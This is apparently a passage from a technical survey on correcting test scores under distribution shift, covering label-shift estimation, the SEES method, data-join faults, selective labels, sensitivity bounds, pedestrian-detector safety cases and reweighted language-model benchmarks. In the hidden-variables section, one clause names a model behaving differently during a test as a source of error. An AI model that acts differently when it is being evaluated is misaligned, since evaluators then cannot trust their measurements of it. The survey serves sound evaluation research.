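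### Weights that depend on the true class

Under label shift, a test case of class $y$ has weight $w_y = q(y)/p(y)$. In the example this is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for positives and 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for negatives. The tester knows the true class of every test case but has to infer the class shares in operation from the classifier's predictions $\hat y$. For each predicted class $i$,

$$q(\hat y=i) = \sum_j p(\hat y=i,\,y=j)\,w_j.$$

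The left-hand side comes from the operational sample. The probabilities on the right form the confusion matrix $C$, which the tester measures on the test set. For the example, the equations are

$$0.45\,w_+ + 0.05\,w_- = 0.26,\qquad 0.05\,w_+ + 0.45\,w_- = 0.74,$$

and their solution is 0.4 and 1.6.

Lipton and colleagues prove that this solution converges to the true weights if label shift holds, the test set contains every class that occurs in operation, and the confusion matrix is invertible. The classifier can be inaccurate or badly calibrated, but it has to respond differently to different classes. With 1,000 operational cases and known error rates, the estimated share of positives has a standard error of 1.7 percentage points. If the classifier found only 60% of positives and flagged 40% of negatives, the standard error would be 7.8 points.

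Noise can also make some of the solved weights negative. An optimisation problem of the familiar kind avoids this:

$$\min_{w\ge0}\;\lVert Cw-\mu\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert w-1\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_j p(y=j)\,w_j=1,$$

where $\mu$ lists the operational shares of the predicted classes. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes a published method that likewise penalises the distance from equal weights. The penalty again pulls the result towards the raw score. At $\lambda = 0.04$, the estimated share of positives rises from 20% to 26% and the estimated precision from 69% to 76%.

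Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, use the classifier's probabilities instead of its decisions. Their algorithm starts with equal weights and repeats three steps:

1. For each operational case, multiply the classifier's probability for each class by that class's weight, and rescale the results to sum to 1.
2. Average these probabilities over the operational sample to get new class shares.
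3. Divide the new shares by the test set's shares to get new weights.

Each round increases the likelihood of the operational inputs, so the algorithm is solving

$$\max_{w\ge0}\;\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N\log\sum_y w_y\,p(y\mid z_j)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_y p(y)\,w_y=1.$$

This is KLIEP with the classifier's class probabilities as basis functions. The objective is concave, so any local maximum is global, although Saerens and colleagues warn that the algorithm might stop at a local maximum.

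In one experiment, a neural network was trained on artificial data with equal classes and applied to samples with other mixes. When 10% of cases were positive, the likelihood method estimated 14.7% on average and the linear equations gave 18.1%. When 90% were positive, the estimates were 85.6% and 80.9%. Both methods gave estimates too close to the equal mix in the training data. For the linear equations, a likely reason is that the confusion matrix came from the training data, on which a network usually makes fewer errors than on new data. A tester can avoid this by measuring the matrix on cases that the classifier has not seen. The likelihood method needs accurate probabilities from the classifier, and *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* cites a finding that it does worse than the linear equations when applied naively.

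Saerens and colleagues also give a test for changes in the class shares, based on how much the likelihood rises. In their experiment, it detected every change and gave no false alarms in ten runs where the shares had not changed. But the test assumes label shift, so a significant result could equally come from a change in the inputs within each class.

### When the label and a few features shift together

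Both the class mix and some features can change at once. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, give the example of a company whose customers start leaving more often in some states and less often in others. They define a sparse joint shift, in which the label and at most $m$ features, $x_I$, can change together. The distribution of the other features, given $x_I$ and the label, must stay the same:

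$$p(x_{\text{rest}}\mid x_I,y)=q(x_{\text{rest}}\mid x_I,y).$$

The correct weight then depends only on $x_I$ and $y$. Label shift is the case with $m=0$, and covariate shift confined to a few features also fits the definition.

If the tester knows which feature has shifted, the method amounts to a separate label-shift calculation for each value of that feature. One of the paper's experiments predicts positive COVID-19 tests. In the labelled data, the positive rate is 40% among both younger and older people. In the target data, it is 50% among younger people and 80% among older people. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of positives and 10% of negatives in both age groups. It will then flag 50% of the younger people and 74% of the older people in the target data. Solving for the positive rate in each group recovers the 50% and 80%.

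Usually the tester does not know which feature has shifted. The method, SEES, searches for it along with the weights:

$$\min_{I,\,w}\;D\Big(q(x),\;\sum_y w(x_I,y)\,p(x,y)\Big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |I|\le m.$$

The sum over $y$ removes the labels, so the tester can compare the reweighted test inputs with the unlabelled operational inputs. SEES-D does this with histograms of the model's prediction and small groups of features. It finds the weights for each candidate set $I$ by linear regression and keeps the set with the smallest remaining mismatch. For continuous features, SEES-C uses a version of KLIEP with a penalty that favours weights based on few features. SEES-C substitutes the model's probabilities for the unknown $p(y\mid x)$, so errors in those probabilities affect its weights.

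The search has a unique answer only if the remaining features carry enough information about the label. Formally, for the true set $I$ and every other set $J$ of allowed size, the distributions of the features outside both sets must be linearly independent across classes. With two classes, this means the two distributions cannot be proportional. Some features must also remain outside both sets, so $m$ cannot exceed half the number of features. The opening example fails this requirement because its only feature is the predicted class. Label shift and covariate shift therefore both qualify as sparse joint shifts with $m=1$, and there is no other feature to tell them apart.

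In the COVID-19 experiment, the change in age-specific positive rates changed the model's accuracy by 15.5 percentage points. SEES-D estimated a change of 16.7 points, the label-shift equations 26.3 and KLIEP 1.6. SEES-D also correctly identified age as the feature responsible, although the shares of younger and older people had not changed. The distributions of most other features had changed because they varied with the positive rate, so a tester who looked only for changed distributions would have missed age.

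On data split by state or year, with no artificial shift, Chen, Zaharia and Zou report these root-mean-square errors in the estimated change in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Data | SEES-C | SEES-D | Label-shift equations | KLIEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, by state | 2.9 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Income, by state | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Insurance, by year | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 5.0 |

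SEES-C was the most accurate on all three, while SEES-D was slightly worse than the label-shift equations on insurance. The advantage also depends on the shift being sparse. Errors tended to grow as more features shifted, and both versions had large errors in the census tests by Amoukou and colleagues. Differences between states and years may involve more than the label and one or two features.

### A failed data join

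The same recorded inputs can start to have different outcomes because of errors in the records, even when the world has not changed. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that predicts which users of a music-streaming service will not renew their subscriptions. The model's inputs include each user's recent listening activity, which the system gets through a data join, a step that looks up the user's records in another table. If the join fails, the system records zero activity.

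Leest and colleagues simulated a fall in listening, a join that failed for a random half of users, and both together. They estimated the model's F1 score, the harmonic mean of its precision and the share of positives it finds. The table gives the average error of these estimates on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
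| Behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Data join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Importance weighting was almost exact when users listened less, but worse than no correction when the join failed. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose 10% of test users are inactive and 60% of them leave, while only 10% of active users leave. The model predicts that everyone with zero recorded activity will leave, for an F1 score of 0.48. Then the join fails for half of the users. The share with zero recorded activity rises to 55%, but most of them are still listening, and only 19% will leave. Weighting raises the share of inactive test users to 55% and treats 60% of them as leaving. It estimates an F1 score of 0.71, when the true score has fallen to 0.30.

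True activity still predicts leaving as well as before, but recorded activity does not. The covariate shift assumption therefore holds only for the true inputs, while the model and the tester have the recorded ones. Optimal transport relies on the opposite assumption, that the records have changed but the outcomes have not. It pairs operational inputs with labelled cases and keeps the labels, so it fails when users really do listen less.

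The remedy that Leest and colleagues propose is to reproduce the fault on the test set before weighting it:

1. Use the data system's logs to find what went wrong and how often, such as the share of failed joins.
2. Damage the test inputs in the same way, keeping their labels, and run the model on them.
3. Compute weights only from features that the fault did not affect, or from operational cases that escaped it, if it struck at random.
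4. Compute the weighted score from the damaged inputs.

In the small example, setting activity to zero for a random half of the test users gives the correct F1 score of 0.30, and no weights are needed because the population has not changed. Leest and colleagues apply the method to missing values, stale data and changed calculations, such as an altered currency conversion. These are the average errors in F1 on the subscription data:

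| Fault | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Fault only | Population only | Fault and population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing values | 0.112 | 0.099 | 0.102 | 0.095 | 0.068 |
| Stale data | 0.114 | 0.170 | 0.116 | 0.090 | 0.085 |
| Changed calculations | 0.113 | 0.102 | 0.113 | 0.083 | 0.076 |

The combined method did best here and in most of the tests on other data, including 12 public datasets and a set of taxi journeys. Loan default was an exception. Assuming no change gave the best estimate of its F1 score when values were missing, and reproducing only the fault gave the best estimate when calculations had changed.

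All the faults were simulated, and the main experiments assumed that the tester had identified each one. When Leest and colleagues combined four faults, the average error rose with the number left unidentified. The remaining errors of 0.07 to 0.09 in the table are also substantial. In a simulated twelve-week deployment, the method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of users who left almost doubled. The fall also occurred without the added faults, and its cause is unknown, so the tester could not have got any warning from the logs or the unaffected features.

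### Hidden variables and selective labels

The premise also fails if a hidden variable affects errors and its distribution changes. Examples are the distance to the pedestrian and whether a model behaves differently during a test. Medical research has the same problem. Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya (2017), in *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap*, describe a 1990 review of observational studies that found strong support for the idea that carotenoids in the diet reduce the risk of lung cancer. Four years later, a large randomised trial found 18% more lung cancer among men who took beta carotene. The most probable explanation is that people who take vitamins are healthier and better off to begin with, in ways the observational studies did not fully record.

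Hidden variables are especially likely when earlier decisions determined which cases have labels. A bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan, and a court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if it releases the defendant. *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) studies such selective labels. Weights based on the recorded features correct the score if, among people with the same recorded features, selection is unrelated to the outcome. This holds if the bank decided from those features alone, perhaps with some randomness. It fails if the loan officer also relied on an unrecorded impression, or if creditworthy applicants more often took a loan elsewhere.

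Suppose an officer sees applicants with identical records and approves the 60% who make a good impression. Of these, 5% default, while 15% of the others would have. A model that predicts repayment for all of them is wrong 5% of the time on the labelled cases and 9% of the time on all applicants. Weighting on the recorded features cannot close this gap, because it gives all these applicants the same weight. Some institutions assign cases to decision makers at random. This helps because lenient officers' approvals provide outcomes for some applicants whom stricter officers would have turned down. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) notes that researchers often use this random assignment to evaluate predictive algorithms.

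Kallus and Zhou applied weights to New York's stop-and-frisk records, in which police found out whether people had a weapon only by stopping them. They trained a model to decide whom to search and adjusted it so that it targeted 11% of innocent people in every racial group in the records. After they reweighted the records to match the city's population by precinct and race, the figure was still 11% for white people, but 14% for Black people, 15% for Black Hispanic people and 20% for white Hispanic people.

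The weights show that error rates can be equal among the people stopped but unequal in the city as a whole. The size of the differences is less certain, because Kallus and Zhou assume that, within each precinct and racial group, the other features have the same distribution among the people stopped as in the whole population. Those features include 30 recorded reasons for suspicion, which are presumably more common among the people police chose to stop.

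### Best and worst scores under bounded errors

When the tester cannot rule out a hidden variable, sensitivity analysis shows how much one could change the estimate. The idea dates from 1959, when Cornfield and colleagues responded to the suggestion that a genetic trait might explain the link between smoking and lung cancer. According to Zhao and colleagues, Cornfield's group concluded that the trait would have to be nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers to explain the link, which seemed unlikely.

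For a weighted score, the tester lets each true weight $v_i$ differ from the estimated weight $w_i$ by at most a factor $\Lambda\ge1$ and solves two problems:

$$\min_v\ \text{and}\ \max_v\;\;\frac{\sum_i v_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_i v_i}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{w_i}{\Lambda}\le v_i\le\Lambda\,w_i.$$

*Design Sensitivity and Its Implications for Weighted Observational Studies* (2023) bounds the weights in this way, whereas Zhao and colleagues bound the odds that a case enters the labelled sample. Finding the worst or best score means optimizing a ratio of two linear functions, which a standard substitution turns into a linear program. A miss rate needs no solver, because its worst score comes from multiplying the weight of every miss by $\Lambda$ and dividing every other weight by $\Lambda$, and its best score comes from doing the reverse.

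This ignores the pedestrian engineer's knowledge of each light and weather condition's share of operation. The true weights must match all four shares, so misses can gain weight only if other images from the same condition lose weight. With those four equations added, the range for the engineer's estimate $\hat L$ of 6.8% runs from $\hat L/\Lambda$ to $\Lambda\hat L$ for the values of $\Lambda$ below.

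| $\Lambda$ | Range without the condition shares | Range with the condition shares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| 1.1 | 5.7%–8.1% | 6.2%–7.5% |
| 1.5 | 3.1%–14.1% | 4.5%–10.2% |
| 2 | 1.8%–22.6% | 3.4%–13.6% |

For continuous features, *Design Sensitivity and Its Implications for Weighted Observational Studies* notes that the tightest ranges require quantile regression, but it uses the simpler, wider ranges.

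These ranges do not include sampling error. Zhao and colleagues account for it by computing the best and worst scores for each bootstrap sample. The interval runs from the 2.5th percentile of the best scores to the 97.5th percentile of the worst. With $\Lambda=1.5$ and the condition shares, the engineer's 95% interval widens from 4.6%–9.0% to 3.1%–13.5%.

A tester can also report the smallest $\Lambda$ that would overturn a conclusion. If the detector may miss at most 10% of pedestrians, that value is 10/6.8, or about 1.5. The detector passes unless misses are at least 1.5 times as common in operation as in the test set under the same conditions. Allowing for sampling error reduces the value to 10/9.0, or 1.1, so even a weak hidden variable could overturn the conclusion. In a study of bank lending, *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* similarly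 reports the amount of hidden selection at which a measured disparity between income groups would disappear.

Choosing a plausible $\Lambda$ is harder because the data contain no information about an unrecorded variable. One approach is to hide a recorded feature and see how much the weights change. If the engineer matches light but not rain, rainy-day images get a weight of 0.75 instead of 1.5, so rain corresponds to a $\Lambda$ of 2. A hidden variable as influential as rain would give a range of 3.4% to 13.6%.

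That range is pessimistic, because leaving out rain changed the estimate by only 0.9 points. The factor of 2 describes how strongly rain affects the weights, while the worst case also assumes that every error in the weights pushes the estimate in the same direction. *Automatic debiased machine learning and sensitivity analysis for sample selection models* (2026) handles this by leaving out recorded features one at a time and measuring how much of the outcome and of the selection each one explains, and how closely the two effects align. These benchmarks are only as reliable as the similarity between the recorded features and the hidden one.

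### Labelling some operational cases

A few labels from operation can settle a large disagreement between estimates. In the opening example, the tester could draw 50 flagged cases at random and find their true classes. About 35 of them should be positive under label shift and 45 under covariate shift, a gap of more than three standard deviations. Drawing only flagged cases saves effort, because precision depends only on those cases and the classifier's predictions already identify them.

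Small violations take far more labels to detect. Suppose pedestrians on dry nights are further away in operation than in the test set, so the detector misses 14% of them instead of 8%. Its overall miss rate is 8.3%, but the weighted score still averages 6.8%. If the engineer labels 400 random operational images, the difference between the miss rate on those images and the weighted score has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. The check could easily fail to detect a true difference of 1.5 points, so passing it would not show that the weighted score is accurate.

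The labels can also correct the estimate. Let $\hat m(z)$ be the loss predicted for an operational image, such as the test miss rate for its condition. The engineer averages the predictions over all $N$ operational images and adds the average prediction error on the $r$ labelled ones:

$$\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N\hat m(z_j)+\frac1r\sum_{j\in\text{labelled}}\big(\ell_j-\hat m(z_j)\big).$$

The first term is the weighted score. If the labelled images are a random sample of those seen in operation, the second term removes the score's bias, whatever its cause. With 400 labels, the expected correction is 1.5 points, which brings the average estimate to the true 8.3%.

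The drawback is that the correction is noisy. Its standard error is about 1.3 points, compared with 1.4 for the miss rate of the 400 labelled images alone. The test set adds little precision because knowing the light and rain is not enough to predict which particular pedestrians the detector will miss. Predictions that separate likely misses from likely successes would help more. An engineer who trusts the weighted score needs no operational labels, but protecting against changed outcomes takes nearly as many as measuring the miss rate directly.

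Chen, Zaharia and Zou suggest adding a small number of target labels to SEES as a next step, and Leest and colleagues tested a similar idea. They estimated how much a model would gain from repairing a data fault, with and without operational labels among the variables used for weighting. When the fault was missing values, including the labels reduced the average error in the estimated accuracy gain from 0.47 to 0.27 percentage points on the 12 public datasets. Labels helped more when the populations differed more, but they did not consistently improve estimates of AUC, which measures how well a model ranks positives above negatives. The test was retrospective and used labels for the whole operational batch, so it does not show how much a small sample of labels would help.

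Operational labels also often arrive late. They took 37 days in the subscription example and can take months for loans. A tester can use late labels to check the weighting method by weighting the test set to match operation two months ago, then comparing the weighted score with the outcomes that have since arrived. Success on past data does not rule out a new fault in this week's records. The labelled cases must also be a random sample of operation, or the tester must know how they were chosen. If they come from users who report the mistakes they notice, the labels are selective and the check misses the mistakes that users didn't notice.

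## Reshaping test sets for safety assessment

Before a manufacturer puts an automated vehicle or train into service, it usually prepares a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Test scores are part of that evidence. They have to apply to the system's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions the system has to handle, such as types of road, weather and times of day. The scores also have to stay valid after deployment, when the mix of those conditions may change.

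*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives an example in which two testers report accuracies of 94% and 86% for the same classifier because they used different mixes of cats and dogs. Correcting such scores requires knowing the mix in operation, but a safety case often has to be ready before there is any operational data to sample. Wiesbrock therefore proposes a probability model of the operational design domain, with train operation as the main example. Experts state how common each condition is and how the conditions depend on one another, and an algorithm fills in the joint distribution. Engineers can draw representative test cases from the model or use it to re-evaluate old test results.

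But the experts' figures may be wrong, so *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses intervals for the operational probabilities. If each of the pedestrian engineer's four shares could be off by three percentage points, the miss rate in operation could be anywhere from 6.2% to 7.4%.

### Described conditions and sensor data

*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the distribution of conditions in the ODD from the distribution of sensor data. People describe conditions in words, such as "night, rain, pedestrian crossing", but the detector receives pixels. A new camera changes the pixels even if the conditions stay the same.

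Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *Methodology for Test Case Allocation based on a Formalized ODD*, describe a camera that checks for people behind a reversing truck. A simulator can put the sun at the right height and angle, but they judged that it could not reproduce the glare reliably, so they assigned those tests to a scale-model truck with real hardware. Weighting the simulated images to match the sun's positions in operation could still give the wrong score, because the glare in the images may be unrealistic.

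Matching sensor data has the opposite problem, because it is hard to tell which conditions the match covers. A safety case needs to state those conditions in terms of the operational design domain (ODD).

### Removing test cases to match neuron histograms

Once a system is in use, privacy concerns or technical limits may prevent engineers from collecting its images. *Safety Performance of Neural Networks in the Presence of Covariate Shift* (Cheng, Ruess and Theodorou, 2023) proposes recording only the outputs of selected neurons in the network. Each neuron's range of outputs is divided into bins. For each image, a vehicle adds one to the count for the bin that each neuron's output falls in, and can then discard the image. With 20 neurons and 30 bins each, it stores 600 counts, however far it drives.

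The engineer has to set the bins before seeing any operational images, so Cheng and colleagues first calculate limits for each neuron's output. Pixel values have a known range, and passing that range through the network layer by layer gives the lowest and highest values each neuron could produce. In a small example, one neuron can output 0 to 14 and another 0 to 5, so five bins of width 3 cover both. The limits are cautious, so many bins may stay empty.

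The test set matches operation if, for every neuron and bin, the share of test images in the bin is within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of the operational share. Otherwise, the method removes as few test images as possible to achieve a match. With one neuron, the engineer only has to remove images from the overfull bins. With several, an image may be in an overfull bin for one neuron and a scarce bin for another, so the method has to consider all the neurons together.

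Let $b_i$ be 1 if the method removes test image $i$ and 0 if it keeps it. Let $h_{uj}$ be the share of operational images for which neuron $u$ falls in bin $j$, and let $S_{uj}$ be the set of test images in that bin. The problem is

$$\min_b \sum_{i=1}^n b_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad \left|\,h_{uj}-\frac{\sum_{i\in S_{uj}}(1-b_i)}{\sum_i(1-b_i)}\right|\le\epsilon\;\text{ for all } u,j,\qquad b_i\in\{0,1\}.$$

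The fraction is the bin's share of the images kept. It looks non-linear because the unknowns appear in the denominator, but multiplying by the number of images kept solves this. With $k_i = 1-b_i$, the constraints become

$$-\epsilon\sum_i k_i\;\le\;h_{uj}\sum_i k_i-\sum_{i\in S_{uj}}k_i\;\le\;\epsilon\sum_i k_i.$$

Since $h_{uj}$ and $\epsilon$ are known, these constraints are linear, so standard software for mixed-integer linear programming can solve the problem. Cheng and colleagues also considered Kullback–Leibler divergence as the measure of mismatch, but its logarithm would make the constraints non-linear.

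If no subset matches, the rewritten constraints still hold when every $k_i$ is zero. A solver that may remove any image then removes them all, which shows the engineer that the test set has a gap. If a subset does match, the engineer computes the safety performance indicator, such as the miss rate, as a plain average over the images kept. The result can reveal a change that a detector of unfamiliar inputs would not flag, because the indicator can worsen even when every operational image resembles a test image.

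### The feasibility study

Cheng and colleagues tried the method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images. They built a test set in which 7, 8 and 9 each made up about 20% of the images, and an operational set of 5,300 images with far fewer of those digits. The method matched 20 neurons close to the network's output, with a bin width of 1 and a tolerance of 0.01. It could remove any of 7,000 to 20,000 images, depending on the experiment, and usually took less than 15 minutes on a laptop.

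In most experiments, reducing the test set brought its mix of digits closer to the mix in operation, although the method had no access to the operational labels. However, the paper does not compare the estimated safety performance with the actual performance, so it does not show that the new score is more accurate.

The experiment was also favourable to the method, because changing the mix of digits produces label shift and neurons close to the output respond strongly to the digit. The study does not test whether these neurons would also reveal a change in lighting or in the distance to a pedestrian.

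### Removal compared with weighting

Removing images is a restricted form of weighting in which the remaining images all have the same weight and the removed images have a weight of zero. Allowing each $k_i$ to take any value from 0 to 1 turns the integer programme into an ordinary linear programme. Dividing the $k_i$ by their average gives weights that average 1.

The objective is still to maximise the sum of the $k_i$. At the solution the largest $k_i$ is 1, so the largest weight is $n/\sum_i k_i$. The linear programme therefore finds the matching weights whose largest value is as small as possible.

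For the engineer's four conditions and an exact match, apart from rounding, the two methods give:

| Condition | Test images | Kept by removal | $k_i$ if shared equally | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 700 | 150 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| Day, rain | 100 | 50 | 0.50 | 1.5 |
| Night, dry | 150 | 83 | 0.56 | 1.67 |
| Night, rain | 50 | 50 | 1 | 3 |
| All | 1,000 | 333 | | average 1 |

The test set has only 50 rainy-night images, and these must make up 15% of the images kept, so removal can keep at most about 333 images. Weighting uses all 1,000. The standard error is 1.3 percentage points with removal and 1.1 with weighting. The difference is modest because both methods use all 50 rainy-night images, which contribute most of the noise.

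Removing images also leaves open which ones to keep within each condition. Depending on the solver's choice, the 333 images kept could include anywhere from 10 misses to all 42, for a miss rate between 3.0% and 12.6%. Choosing at random within each condition gives a miss rate that averages 6.8% over many draws, which matches the weighted score.

The linear programme has a similar weakness. The software that solves it often returns a solution in which most $k_i$ are still exactly 0 or 1. As with kernel mean matching, the engineer can avoid this by giving images with the same features the same $k_i$.

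Neuron histograms introduce a further ambiguity because each neuron has its own histogram. Suppose the engineer treats light and rain as two neurons and matches only the totals of 40% night and 30% rain. Removing 500 dry-day images achieves this and leaves 500 images. Rainy nights then make up 10% of the reduced set instead of the true 15%, and the miss rate is 6.4%. Raking to the same totals gave 6.9%, so minimising the number of images removed is another way of choosing a miss rate from the range that the totals allow.

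Statisticians use a similar method to compare medical treatments. *Profile Matching for the Generalization and Personalization of Causal Inferences* (2021) selects the largest unweighted sample that matches a target population's profile, and needs only that profile, not individual records. *Large Sample Properties of Matching for Balance* (2019) notes that such integer programmes resemble the convex problems used for balancing weights, except that they are restricted to whole numbers. The practical advantage of removing cases is that it produces an ordinary test set, which engineers can inspect and use with software that does not accept weights.

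### Weighting crash records

Engineers assess driver-assistance systems by simulating crashes with and without the system, so the mix of crashes affects the estimated benefit. Many databases contain mainly severe crashes. The US database CISS covers only crashes in which at least one vehicle needed a tow, and the German database GIDAS covers only crashes that injured someone.

Wu, Flannagan and colleagues (2024), in *Model-Based Generation of Representative Rear-End Crash Scenarios Across the Full Severity Range*, combined these databases with recordings from instrumented cars, which include minor crashes. They then weighted the records to match a reference distribution. Dividing crashes into bands of severity and weighting each band would fail wherever a band had no records, so they used nearest neighbours instead:

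1. Draw a crash from the reference distribution, for example of the change in speed that the impact causes in the vehicle in front.
2. Find the $k$ most similar recorded crashes.
3. Divide one unit of weight among them, with more for the closest.
4. Repeat for many draws and rescale the weights.

Records that are never among the nearest to a reference crash get no weight. In one dataset, 324 of 524 records kept a weight above zero, as did 852 of 913 in another, which Wu and colleagues matched on four variables. The method returns weights even when no record resembles the reference crash, so using it requires assuming that the nearest records can stand in for missing ones. Because many of the records came from Germany, it also requires assuming that rear-end crashes happen in much the same way there as in the United States.

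The larger dataset did not differ significantly from the reference in statistical tests, but Wu and colleagues caution that this does not prove that the two match. The tests also had limited power, since the reported p-values are consistent with an effective sample size of roughly 100, far below 852.

Wu and colleagues then simulated 5,000 crashes and raked them to the reference distributions. Two of 61 comparisons still showed significant differences. The larger difference was among crashes in which both vehicles started at rest, which made up about 16% of the reference set. The simulation produced too few crashes with a small initial gap because its drivers accelerated less aggressively than real ones, and raking could not add the missing cases.

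### Operational profiles

In reliability engineering, an operational profile is a quantitative description of how people will use a piece of software. Weighting each condition's failure rate by its share of use gives the probability of failure per demand, where a demand is an occasion on which the system has to respond. In the pedestrian example, the engineer's four shares are a small operational profile, each image is a demand, and the probability of failure per demand is 6.8%.

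*Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021) combines the operational profile with evidence of robustness, meaning evidence that a classifier's answer stays the same when an input changes slightly. It argues that a reliability estimate is not convincing without such evidence, because a classifier that is right about one image may be wrong about a slightly different one.

A safety case also has to measure errors in the right unit. A pedestrian usually appears in many successive images, and the detector may miss the person in some of them but still find them in time. A miss rate of 6.8% per image therefore does not mean that the car fails to notice 6.8% of pedestrians. Crash rates per mile avoid this problem but still depend on where and when the miles were driven. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) discusses a comparison of human drivers with Waymo's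 driverless cars over 7.14 million miles, and notes that such comparisons must match geography, road type, operating conditions and operational design domain (ODD).

### Weighting road tests only where they differ

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*, use weights to compare road tests that took place in different traffic. A neural network first summarises each driving scenario as a short list of numbers. A classifier then tries to tell the two sets of scenarios apart:

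- If it cannot, the method leaves the scores unweighted.
- If the difference is moderate, the method finds the regions where the sets differ and weights only the scenarios there, with a cap on the weights.
- If the difference is large, the method reports the mismatch and does not attempt local weighting.

Lu and colleagues show that weighting with known weights reduces the expected squared error when it removes more squared bias than it adds variance. The pedestrian detector's raw score has a bias of 2.6 points, so weighting reduces the error if the test set has more than about 130 images.

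The theory assumes that the same version of the driving software produced both sets of scenarios. This matters when comparing versions, because the network's inputs include the test vehicle's own movements. If a new version brakes earlier, its scenarios will differ, and the weights could treat this improvement as a change in traffic.

### Rare but severe situations

Safety engineers commonly define risk as exposure times severity, where exposure is how often a situation occurs. Matching the test set to the operational distribution corrects only the exposure. Abrecht and colleagues point out that rare events with severe consequences can affect safety as much as frequent, milder ones, and that average scores can hide the rare events.

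Suppose a child runs out in front of the car in 0.1% of operational images. The detector misses 40% of these children, and the engineer judges each of these misses to be 200 times as harmful as an ordinary miss.

| Situation | Share of operation | Miss rate | Added to overall miss rate | Expected harm per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child runs out | 0.1% | 40% | 0.04 points | 0.080 |
| All others | 99.9% | 6.8% | 6.79 points | 0.068 |

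These children account for more than half of the expected harm but have almost no effect on the overall miss rate. If a software update doubled their miss rate to 80%, the overall miss rate would rise by only 0.04 percentage points, while the expected harm would rise by 54%.

If the engineer adds 50 such images to the test set, weighting makes them count as about one image in total. Removal would discard nearly all of them. With a tolerance of one percentage point, removal would also accept a test set with none of them, because their share in operation is smaller than the tolerance.

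It is better to use the weights only for exposure and put severity in the loss. The expected harm is then the weighted average of severity times the outcome (1 for a miss, 0 otherwise), and all 50 images contribute to the estimate. The severity figures are judgments, so the engineer should also try other values. With a severity factor of 50 instead of 200, the children account for 23% of the expected harm.

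Deliberately testing more hazardous situations could also reduce the driving needed, but the review *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) found no published attempt to justify a specific reduction in real-world mileage from especially challenging road tests.

### Reporting severe cases separately

*Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026) proposes a separate audit set for dangerous situations. Testers rank cases by severity, exposure, how hard the hazard is to detect, and the risk that good average performance leads people to trust the system too much. The highest-ranked cases form the audit set, and the testers report any gaps in coverage alongside the results.

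For the pedestrian detector, the report should give the 20 misses among the 50 images of children separately from the weighted miss rate. It should also set a separate limit for such cases, so that good performance on dry days cannot compensate for failures to detect children. The report should also include the expected harm and the severity figures used to calculate it.

If the engineer reshaped the test set by removing cases, readers need to know how many of those cases were severe and how much the score varies between equally good selections. They also need the source and date of the operational data. Abrecht and colleagues note that ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, requires monitoring after deployment. New histograms from the vehicles can show when to recompute the score, but engineers need a correct label or a report of what happened to recognise that the detector has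 missed a child.

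## Reweighting language-model evaluations

A test case for a language model is a prompt, and the loss depends on how an evaluator scores the model's response. The test distribution is the mix of prompts in a benchmark, and the operational distribution is the mix of prompts that real users send. Evaluators can compare the two distributions by topic, length or language, or by embeddings from a neural network.

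The two mixes usually differ because few benchmark authors sample from real use. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 7% relied entirely on random sampling, and those sampled from tasks that their authors had defined. One example in the review is a maths exam that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score would not predict performance on larger numbers.

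Reweighting assumes that matched inputs have the same distribution of outcomes in testing and in operation. This seems unusually safe for language models when the model, its settings and the complete prompt, including system instructions and earlier messages, are the same, because the distribution of responses shouldn't then depend on who sends the prompt. But complete prompts rarely recur, so evaluators have to match on coarser features, such as topic or embedding. Requests that match on these can still differ greatly. For example, a request to fix a bug may concern ten lines of code in a benchmark and ten thousand in use.

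### Two earlier examples

*The Gap on GAP* (Kocijan, Camburu and Lukasiewicz, 2021) weighted a test of gender bias. GAP contains 2,000 passages from Wikipedia, and a system has to work out whom a pronoun in each passage refers to. Kocijan and colleagues divide accuracy on feminine pronouns by accuracy on masculine ones, so an unbiased system should score 1. However, the feminine passages contain more names (6.30 on average, compared with 5.55 in the masculine passages), and the right name tends to be further from the pronoun. Picking names at random therefore scores 0.85, even though it cannot be biased.

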